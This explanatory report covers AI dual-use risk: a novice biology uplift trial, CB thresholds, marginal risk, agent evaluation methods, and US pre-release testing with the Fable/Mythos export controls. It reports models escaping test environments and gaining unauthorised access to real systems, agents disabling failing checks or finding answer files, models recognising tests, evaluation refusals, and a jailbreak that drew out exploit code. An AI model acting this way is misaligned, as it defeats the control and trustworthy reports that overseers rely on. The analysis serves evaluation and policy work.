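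Only four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which is not a significant difference. Models seemed to help with growing cells, where 69% of people with models succeeded compared with 55% of those without, though this difference just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a lower chance of success and more than double the chance.

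The main result is only weak evidence that models make no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is better evidence against a very large effect, such as models turning most novices into competent virologists within two months.

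The participants' difficulties also explain why the result may not hold for later models. When people asked for help with DNA assembly, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology, such as Biomni Lab, make far fewer such errors. The models in the trial, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, are now well over a year old. But both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that much of what they lacked was manual skill, and a better chatbot may not help much with that.

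An agent with tools could check a design with specialist software before anyone ordered materials, and if it controlled automated laboratory equipment, the user would need less manual skill. Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not estimate the effect of such tools, or the worst case. They also mention demonstrations in which AI "co-scientists" sped up the work of trained researchers, who can recognise bad answers that a novice would miss. However, the trial gave its participants an equipped laboratory and left out the work of obtaining materials and joining the steps into one project, so even a novice who had passed every task would have been a long way from a weapon.

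### Thresholds for biological risk

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. CB-1 concerns help with existing weapons, and CB-2, the higher threshold, concerns help with novel ones. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes CB-2 as the point where a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a new weapon. The novice trial therefore has little bearing on CB-2.

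Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the second judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5 in its *System Card* (2026). Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and these limited how well it could substitute for scarce human experts.

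*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an expert exercise with Mythos 5.2. Participants had 16 hours for a research task on either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth metals. In the virus task, 13 of 16 said they could not have finished in that time without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in the metals task. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic again decided that the model fell short of CB-2.

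Mowshowitz, a commentator who regularly reviews these documents, agrees with that decision but wants to know what result would have changed it. He also doubts that the method would reveal a sudden jump in advance. Both complaints are reasonable. If one exercise shows the time saved nearly doubling while feasibility remains low, the verdict depends on which measure the company considers decisive. MCNAIR's review adds that the evidence depends on labor-intensive tests, and that the newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of dated from May. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company also updated the threshold for novel weapons by August. SB 53 allows this, since it requires large developers to define and assess their own thresholds.

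Once a model reaches CB-1, public safety depends largely on its safeguards. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to everyone with strong biology safeguards, and offers the same model with looser ones, as Mythos 5.2, to organisations it has verified, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Filters that are too broad obstruct ordinary research. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% in August but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Filters can also be off, and that same month Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported an eleven-month gap in filtering those chats, which Anthropic had disclosed itself.

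The known cases of worrying use involve trained people. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that the company found about 35 research efforts of potential concern in 30 days of activity. The company described five cases, all involving working scientists, and could not tell whether they intended harm. In one, somebody wanted help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have*). A scientist who already has a laboratory and manual skill may gain more from a model than any of the trial's novices did, so future trials should include such scientists.

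### The marginal-risk argument

A model that only repeats what is in any textbook has not made the public less safe. On this reasoning, rules should count only marginal risk, which is the difference between what people can do with the model and what they could do with other available means. NTIA took this approach to open models in 2024. It noted that information may not be the highest barrier to a weapon, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. It also stated that no model at the time gave any uplift on these tasks beyond what the internet offered. Anthropic's CB-1 judgements have since made that claim out of date.

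The principle is hard to dispute, but its results depend on what counts as the other means available. A company deciding whether to release a model can truthfully say that a rival already sells something similar, so its own release adds little risk. If every company reasons this way, the total risk can grow greatly without any one of them being responsible. Suppose each of five successive models makes an attacker's success 1.2 times as likely as the one before. Each increase looks small, but together they multiply the attacker's chance of success by 1.2^5, or about 2.5. A lawmaker can regulate all the companies at once, and so should compare the model with a world that has no such models.

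SB 53 does this, because its exclusion for public information applies only to sources "other than a foundation model". The European code does allow comparison with another model, but only one whose risks its developer has good reason to consider acceptable. If that model loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another or to do the full assessment.

Public information can also be hard to use. An attacker may not know which of a hundred papers is right or why an experiment failed, and a model that answers such questions helps the attacker even if every fact is in a library. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the public source to be in "substantially similar form", since an organised plan is arguably a different form from scattered papers. The exclusion also covers only information that a model outputs. It does not cover an agent's actions, such as running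 a laboratory machine or breaking into a server, even if a public manual describes them.

A third difficulty is that uplift is hard to measure. Hong and colleagues' trial could easily have missed a real effect, so a finding of no significant uplift should not be enough to dismiss the danger. Small effects may also matter if a model encourages more people to try, and in the trial people with models were more likely to start the tasks. But without some comparison of this kind, developers would have to block most biology requests. Marginal risk is the right quantity to estimate, provided that the baseline excludes other models and uncertain results are treated as uncertain.

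### Agents connected to infrastructure

Infrastructure is at risk both from outside attacks by agents and from operators connecting agents to their own machinery. Government tests of the risk from outside attacks are still inconclusive for industrial equipment. The European code lists access to physical systems, including critical infrastructure, among the sources of systemic risk.

Suppose a water company lets an agent adjust the chemicals in its treatment plant. A sensor fails, the agent acts on the false reading, and 200 people become seriously ill. California's SB 53 seems not to treat this as a catastrophic risk, even though the number of casualties is four times the law's threshold. The agent has not helped with a weapon or evaded anyone's control, and its mistake is not a cyberattack and would probably not be murder or assault if a human made it. The European code does mention major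 accidents and risks to critical infrastructure as examples for developers to consider. A much older model might make the same mistake, though, in which case the risk would hardly be specific to the most capable models.

The operator is mainly responsible for preventing the accident. It could let the agent recommend doses and have an engineer approve them, or fit a pump that cannot exceed a safe dose whatever the software commands. The pump is better because it still works when the engineer is tired or an attacker has hijacked the agent. Executive Order 14409 helps utilities defend themselves, but none of the tasks that the Congressional Research Service lists concerns how a utility should limit its own agents. NSPM-11 requires controllable systems, but only for national security agencies. European rules require quick reporting after a disaster. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of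 Practice* gives a deadline of two days if a model has led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

### Loss of control

California and the EU define loss of control differently. California's SB 53 applies the term only when a model evades control, which suggests that the model must do something to escape. The European code applies it whenever humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, so a model that had spread to thousands of computers might qualify even if it had never resisted anyone.

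OpenAI's models carried out the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face after exploiting a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic reviewed its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. It is not clear that the Claude models evaded anyone, since a model may reach the internet through a connection somebody left open. OpenAI's case fits the Californian wording better, because its models had to break through a barrier.

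Anthropic still gives a low rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those whose aims differ from what their developers intended. Its August risk report relies partly on the claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken both claims.

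### Harm below the threshold and harm in many pieces

The July incidents caused no known deaths and no publicly known damage near a billion dollars, so they were not catastrophes in California's sense. But the statute defines a risk, and a small event can be good evidence of a large risk. If an agent disables one city's ambulance dispatch for a night and 12 people die, the developer should ask whether the agent could have done the same in ten cities at once. The agent's ability and the failed safeguard would be the same in both cases, and the number of deaths may depend mostly on luck.

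Damage spread over many incidents is harder to fit into the definition. Suppose fraudsters use agents to steal $2,000 from each of 600,000 people, a total of $1.2 billion. If one agent ran the whole campaign without supervision, a court might call it a single incident, a term that SB 53 does not define. If hundreds of unrelated gangs used the same model, each theft would surely be a separate incident, and the total would not matter. Many of the gangs would supervise their agents, which would exclude those thefts anyway.

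The European code handles this case somewhat better, because its criteria include how many people a model reaches and whether harm can spread at scale. In the United States, the task falls to prosecutors and consumer protection agencies, which can act on small losses, but normally only after people have lost money. California's limit makes sense for an emergency office, which should not have to deal with every fraud, but less sense as a guide to what developers should assess before release. Developers are best placed to notice that thousands of small thefts depend on the same weakness in their model, and the law could require them to add up the expected harm from incidents that share one.

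## How dual-use capabilities are evaluated in agents

Developers and governments judge how dangerous a model is mainly by testing it. An agent's test results depend on its tools, budget and number of attempts as well as on the model, so the same model can look harmless in one test and dangerous in another.

### Four kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get the best out of it. A propensity evaluation measures how likely the model is to behave in a certain way. A safeguard test checks whether people can get past the model's safeguards. An uplift study compares what people achieve using the model with what they achieve using other available means, as in the trial with novices in a biology laboratory. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide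 by testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, names all four kinds but gives detailed advice only on automated capability tests.

Suppose a developer fears that a criminal gang could use its new agent to shut down a hospital's network.

| Test | What testers find out | What a reassuring result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether the agent can take over such a network when told to | The testers may have used poor tools or too small a budget |
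| Propensity | Whether the agent breaks into systems that nobody told it to attack | It may still attack when a criminal gives the order |
| Safeguard | Whether a determined user can get past the restrictions | Somebody may find a new way around them or steal the weights |
| Uplift | Whether people get further with the agent than with existing tools | People with more skill or time may gain more |

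No single test covers the whole danger, although a model with little ability may need hardly any safeguards.

### The government's draft method

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) is probably the US government's fullest public account of evaluation methods. The institute, now CAISI, published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. More than 70 experts commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second draft adds appendices on measuring misuse risk, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse.

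NIST took comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025 and seems never to have published a final version. The draft takes its definition of a dual-use foundation model from Executive Order 14110, which President Trump rescinded five days after the draft came out. The guidelines were voluntary and are best read as unfinished official advice, useful for their reasoning.

CAISI has since worked on narrower documents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft called AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The draft covers automated benchmark tests of models and agents, from choosing a benchmark to analyzing the results. AI 800-1 is broader because it also covers what a developer should do about a worrying result.

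But AI 800-1 deals only with deliberate misuse and explicitly excludes accidental harm. It therefore covers capability, safeguard and uplift tests in detail but includes little about propensity. This is a considerable omission for agents, because they can do damage while pursuing an innocent task.

### Threat profiles and proxy tasks

The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers write threat profiles before training begins. Each profile describes a possible attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the model's relevance to each task, and the harm itself. In the hospital case, the attacker might be a gang with some money but no skilled hacker. The gang would have to get into the network, gain wider access, reach the records and backups, and disable them. A foreign intelligence service using the same agent would need a separate profile because its aims and resources are different.

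The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, compared with what the attacker could already do with other tools. The draft's appendix on chemical and biological misuse suggests rating attackers by their expertise, time, access to materials and ability to use models. For agents, the ability to use models may matter most, because attackers who can set up a good scaffold may not need much hacking skill.

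Testers cannot let an agent attack a working hospital, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler stand-ins for real attacks. Of the proxies in the draft, the closest to a real attack is an authorised attempt to break into a real computer system. Testers can also use a safe task that is about as difficult as the dangerous one, for instance by measuring whether a model helps people make a harmless biological agent that resembles a dangerous one. Other options are a single step of the attack, a task that needs similar skills, or a task that is clearly easier.

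Easy tasks are informative mostly when the model fails them. An agent that cannot find a flaw in a few lines of code is unlikely to find one in the hospital's software, but success on the short code does not show that it could. The draft therefore recommends starting with cheap automated tests and moving on to more expensive, more precise ones if the results are unclear or point to a risk. This saves money, provided that the cheap tests are easier than the attack. A written exam on network security might not be easier, because a model could do badly on it by mixing up terms and still get into a network by trial and error with a command line.

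The draft also says that failure on one step can be a strong sign that the model would fail at the whole chain. This holds for an agent working alone, but much less for one with a human partner. If the agent can do everything except get the first password, the gang may buy the password from another criminal. Evaluators should therefore test the agent on every step and compare its weak points with what the attacker in the profile could supply.

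Proxy tasks can also exaggerate the danger. The draft warns that an inexpensive benchmark may suggest dangerous abilities that a stricter test does not confirm. It proposes comparing test results with what happened after similar models were released. This is sensible, but it works only if someone has recorded any misuse of those models.

### Tools, elicitation and budget

Once testers have given the agent its tools and a simulated network, they try to get the model to show its full ability, a step called elicitation. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends raising performance as far as possible by changing the prompts, improving the scaffold or fine-tuning the model. If an attacker could put in more effort than the testers, the developer should allow for the difference when interpreting the score.

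Elicitation can also make a score too high. Testers who adjust a prompt until the agent solves a set of tasks may have found a prompt that works only on that set. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends examining two to five tasks by hand, tuning on 70% to 80% of the tasks, and keeping the rest unseen until the final run.

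With 100 tasks, that might mean 4 for exploration, 72 for tuning and 24 for the final score. Each of the 24 final tasks is worth about four percentage points, so the final set can hardly distinguish a 5% success rate from a 10% one. The network describes these shares as a rule of thumb, and a developer testing for a rare but dangerous ability would do better to write more tasks.

For agents, too small a token budget is probably the more serious error. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, for about 8% of the tasks in its suite of narrow cyber tests, agents succeeded only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. When the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the longest tasks that the best models could complete with 80% reliability went from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14 hours.

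Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, so a tight token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones of most interest in a risk assessment. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget. Over the past year, the trend in the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. UK AISI's earlier estimate that this length doubles every 4.7 months was based on the smaller budget, so it may well understate the pace.

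More computation raises scores on some benchmarks but barely changes them on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points, although the sample had only twelve problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, raising it from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points. On a benchmark of medical questions, scores hardly changed beyond the usual budget. But on UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

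If a run ends while performance is still rising, its score is a lower bound on what the agent can do, so a developer cannot use it to show that a model is below a threshold. The scaffold in these experiments was also deliberately simple, so an attacker with a better one might need fewer tokens.

### Runs with and without safeguards

Testers measuring what a model can do should switch off its safeguards where possible, because a refusal looks much like a failure in the final score. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide by researchers from UK AISI, CAISI and other organisations, gives an example. The researchers ran agents ten times on each of the 40 tasks in Cybench, a benchmark of professional-level hacking competitions, and the scores were unexpectedly low. When they read some of the logs, they found agents that had declined important steps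 as too dangerous or had stopped halfway.

A search for words such as "sorry" found only a few of these cases, because models refuse in different ways. The researchers then had a language model sort the logs into four categories, from earnest effort to persistent refusal. On a sample that a researcher had also labelled, it chose the right category 99% of the time. When an agent gave up and claimed that the task was unsolvable, they counted this as an indirect refusal. That is debatable, because the agent may have been stuck. Running the same tasks on a version of the model without refusals would be a better way to tell whether it was.

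A safeguard test should be run with the restrictions on, by people who try hard to get past them. A draft from the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends using a red team, a group that plays the attacker, with relevant expertise and a reward for success. The team should know at least as much about the model as a real attacker would. If it has less time than an attacker, the developer can compensate by giving it more access or dividing the task into easier parts. The draft also suggests waiving the terms of service and legal liability so that fear of a lawsuit doesn't hold testers back.

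Evaluators need to test the agent both with and without safeguards, because customers use it with safeguards and someone who steals the weights can remove them. If the hospital agent succeeds in 40% of runs without safeguards and 1% with them, an ordinary criminal customer can do little with it, but a thief with the weights can do a great deal. The developer then has to protect the weights well and watch for new ways around the safeguards. If the rates were 3% and 1%, the safeguards would matter much less.

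### Scoring

An agent's work is often easy to score because it changes something that a program can check, such as who controls a server. Written plans are harder to score because an expert or another model has to grade them against a list of criteria. If a model does the grading, testers need to check its grades against human ones.

Agents can also pass a test in ways that testers did not intend. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mentions models that look up benchmark answers online, disable failing checks or find solution files left in the test environment. In December 2025, CAISI published its own account of cheating by agents, according to NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*. Testers can isolate the environment, cut off internet access when the task does not need it, and search the logs for suspicious runs.

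Testers should not discard every unexpected success, though. Opening a forgotten answer file shows nothing about an agent's hacking ability, but exploiting a configuration mistake in the test network is something intruders do, even if the testers had another route in mind.

A model may also do well because its training data included the tasks or their answers, which testers call contamination. Keeping tasks private reduces this risk but prevents outsiders from judging their quality. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, launched in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers have not seen. The programme starts with models that process images and text, so it does not yet solve the problem for cyber agents.

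Tests also become less informative as models improve. UK AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its suite, which take a person up to 12 hours. Evaluators call such a suite saturated because they can no longer use it to distinguish the strongest models or find the limits of their abilities. They can still use it to show that a model has passed a threshold within the suite's range. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in an evaluation is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

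### How the number of attempts changes the verdict

Suppose the agent takes over the simulated hospital network in 5% of its runs, and the developer has set its threshold at 50%. The agent is far below the threshold on a single attempt, but an attacker can make many. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
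|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 50 | 92% |

If an agent has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a slightly better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. A threshold of "50% success" therefore has no definite meaning unless the developer also states how many attempts or how much spending it allows. Cost per success may be a better measure. At a 5% success rate, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average, so if each attempt costs $100 in computing, a success costs about $2,000. The developer can compare that with what the gang in the threat profile could afford.

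A test with only a few runs could miss an ability the agent has. An agent that succeeds at a task 5% of the time will fail ten runs in a row about 60% of the time. Testers would need to see 59 failures in a row to rule out a success rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. Few developers will want to pay for 59 long runs of every test, but a developer who stops after ten failures should not report that the agent "cannot" do the task.

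The calculation depends heavily on whether the attempts are independent. Suppose the 5% is an average over 20 simulated networks. If the agent has a 5% chance on each network, it will take over about 92% of them given 50 attempts at each. If it has a 10% chance on half the networks and none on the rest, it will take over nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% in total. If it always succeeds on one network and never on the other 19, it will take over 5% however often it tries. The average is the same in all three cases, so testers need to publish the success rate for each task.

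Agents tend to repeat their mistakes. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit multiple answers within a run, most unsuccessful runs on three of the benchmarks ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. The researchers also compared one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget. The ten runs raised the success rate from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro, but from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. Each short run had only a tenth of the tokens, so this is not a clean test of independence, but it does suggest that the formula would be far too pessimistic for some tasks.

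For others, it may be too optimistic. A person can read the log of a failed attempt, correct the agent's mistake and start again with better instructions, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first.

How much repeated attempts help an attacker also depends on whether he can recognise a success. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they did not. Someone who tests an exploit on his own copy of a program can see immediately whether it works, so the chance of at least one success is a fair measure of what he can do. It is a poor measure for biological advice, because fifty protocols, only one of them correct, are of little use to someone who needs weeks in a laboratory to try each one.

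### From a score to a decision

AI 800-1 lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable, so two developers could follow the guidelines, get identical results and make opposite decisions. The U.S. AI Safety Institute does recommend a margin of safety between the risk a developer has estimated and the risk it expects in the real world. The margin should be larger when the harm would be more severe or the estimate is less certain, because after a model is released, attackers keep learning how to extend it and get around its safeguards.

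Falling prices are another reason for a margin. The developer might think the gang can afford ten attempts, which would give the agent a 40% chance of success, below the 50% threshold. If the price of an attempt then halves, the same money buys twenty attempts and the chance rises to 64%, so the developer's decision is out of date even though the model has not changed.

When the remaining risk is too high, the draft suggests adding safeguards, taking more time to measure the risk, releasing the model to fewer people or delaying the release. In the hospital case, the developer might first offer the agent only to security firms it has vetted. That would reduce the number of possible attackers and give the developer some evidence from real use. Publishing the weights would be much harder to defend at this stage because nobody can recall them.

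### What the draft lacks for agents

Several comments on the first draft of AI 800-1 raise issues that matter more for agents than for chatbots. In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked the institute to address multi-agent systems, where misuse can spread from one agent to the next, and to include a way to report incidents after release. In its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, the research group IAPS asked for guidelines that cover a model's whole life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. It also asked for attention to "available affordances", roughly the tools, access and other means of acting that a model has.

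The second draft covers the period after release fairly well. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends monitoring for misuse, planning and practising responses, protecting people who report problems, and sharing verified incidents with other developers. NIST later reviewed post-deployment practice and challenges in a separate document, AI 800-4.

Systems of several agents receive much less attention, and none of the draft's seven objectives is specifically about them. This gap has grown more serious since 2024. A developer that tests one agent at a time would miss most of what the coordinated agents in Anthropic's experiment with open-source code could do. The formula for independent attempts would not account for it either, because the attempts stop being independent when agents share what they learn.

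Offensive agents also don't fit the threat profiles well. The profiles start from a human attacker who uses a model for some of the work, although the draft includes tests of fully autonomous systems and gives an automated cyberattack as an example of misuse. If an agent does nearly all of the work, the developer can learn fairly little from the attacker's own skill. In that case, the profile should also state what the agent can access, how long it can run unattended and how many copies the attacker can pay for.

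### What a report has to state

A reader who learns only that a model scored 5% on a cyber test cannot tell whether to worry. To judge the result, an outsider needs to know:

- the threat profile, the kind of test and how the tasks relate to the real harm;
- the number of tasks, where they came from and whether the model could have met them in training;
- the exact version of the model and which safeguards were on;
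- the tools, the scaffold, the internet access and any human help;
- the tokens per attempt, the number of attempts, any feedback the agent received and whether scores were still rising at the limit;
- the scoring rule and, if a model did the grading, how often it agreed with people;
- the success rate on each task, with its uncertainty;
- any refusals, shortcuts or signs of test recognition in the logs;
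- the threshold, the date when the developer set it and the margin of safety.

Suppose the developer reports that the agent ran ten times on each of 20 simulated networks, without safeguards and with 50 million tokens per run. It succeeded in 10 of the 200 runs, all on four networks. The overall success rate is still 5%, but these details show that 50 attempts on each network would probably take over those four, or 20% of the total, and that the 92% figure does not apply. Ten failures on each of the other sixteen networks do not show that they are safe. NIST's AI 800-3, published in February 2026, describes statistical models for this kind of analysis. They estimate how hard each task is and how much each source contributes to the variation in results.

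A developer that sets a threshold after seeing the results can always choose one that the model stays below. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends preregistration, in which testers write down and approve their experiments before they start working with the model. They can still change the plan, but readers will see that they did.

Even a complete report depends on the testers' own reading of the logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that developers should release logs by default, after removing private information and with access restricted to independent evaluators where necessary. Dual-use tests will usually need this restriction, because the log of a successful attack shows how to repeat it. AI 800-1 accepts that a developer may share some details only with national security authorities. The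 developer could still publish the budget, the number of attempts and the success rates, which would be little help to an attacker.

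## Government testing before release

Developers have a stake in the results of their own tests, so several governments now test the strongest models themselves, often before public release. The United States does this mainly by agreement with developers, but in June 2026 it forced two models off the market and asked another company to hold back a third. Critics have argued ever since that its voluntary scheme is effectively a licensing system.

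### Voluntary access, conditional access, inspection and licensing

A government can arrange to test a company's new agent before release in several ways. Under voluntary access, the company may refuse without consequences and may ignore the testers' findings. Under conditional access, it may still refuse, but it then loses something that the government can give or withhold, such as a contract or the lifting of a restriction. Under inspection, the law lets a regulator demand access, but the company may release the agent without waiting for the result. Under licensing, the company may not release the agent until the government agrees, as with new medicines.

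Voluntary and conditional access are hard to tell apart from outside because the threat behind conditional access can go unstated. Inspection and licensing differ mostly in who is harmed when testing is slow. Slow inspection leaves the public exposed to a model that is already on sale, while slow licensing costs the developer sales and keeps the product from people who would have used it well.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

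On paper, access under the federal scheme is voluntary. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up the scheme, including a classified benchmark for determining which models count as covered frontier models. The NSA's director makes that determination. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn its result without learning much about the test.

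The same officials had to design a framework through which developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get it early. The government's access lasts up to 30 days and comes before the partners get the model. A developer that finished a model on 1 March might give it to the government until 31 March, then to a few banks and power companies, and only later to everyone else. The order sets no length for the partner stage and does not specify what happens if testers find something alarming near the end of the 30 days.

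Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only the powers officials can derive from section 3. The order's general provisions leave every agency's other legal powers unchanged. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not rely on the clause if an agency restricted its model under a different law.

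The president may not have given up much with the clause either. Just Security points out that he could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without invoking an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new one from Congress.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

Government testing began before the order. CAISI announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the current administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

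By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. Developers frequently give it versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. The results contribute to "voluntary product improvements". NIST mentions no power to stop a release.

The public learns fairly little from this work. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include all frontier companies. The May agreements reduced the gap in company coverage. The figure of 40 evaluations indicates that CAISI is busy, but not whether any developer changed or delayed a model because of CAISI's findings.

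### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and others spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The government had therefore already tested Fable before release when the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June.

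Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of the cause. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

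If those results are right, the order did little for security. It applied to a single company and left every rival's model on sale, so it should be judged by comparing the restricted model with its rivals. A law for all developers should not excuse a dangerous model because others are also dangerous. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cites anonymous sources for a different possible motive, the fear that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the flaw.

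The episode also showed that nobody had an agreed way to decide how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has since proposed to score each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily others could find it.

Based on the company's evidence, Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion and probably on the second. It might score higher on the third, since asking a model to look for flaws takes little skill. Such a scale would not have bound the Commerce Department, but it would have let both sides argue about something more specific than whether a jailbreak existed.

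On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. According to the department's letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, "a license is no longer required" to export either model. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new filter that, according to Anthropic, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

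Anthropic made several commitments in return for the lifting of the controls. According to The Next Web, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use. Anthropic's own list includes earlier government access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work beside the testers, and computing power for their research. Noqta, a Tunisian technology site, reports that Lutnick's letter reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, though this detail has weaker sourcing than the rest. Even without it, the access was conditional, since Anthropic made its commitments while its best product was under a ban.

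### Whether access to a model is an export

The June order did require a licence, though under export law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department confidentially tell one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China. But the letter applied to foreign nationals everywhere and did not explain which military-intelligence use the models served.

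The main legal question is whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. Handing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the company releases the technology itself. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. The essay cites a 2016 rule in which the department said that potential access to technology is not a release. It adds that the department has classed cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

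The department's best reply would probably be that access allows distillation, in which a rival collects enough of a model's answers to train its own model on them. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Distillation makes access look more like a transfer of the technology. Yet the export rules do not count releasing object code, the machine-readable form of a program, as a deemed export, even though an engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By that standard, the possibility of distillation is not enough to make access a deemed export. The case against the order therefore seems stronger, at least for users inside the United States.

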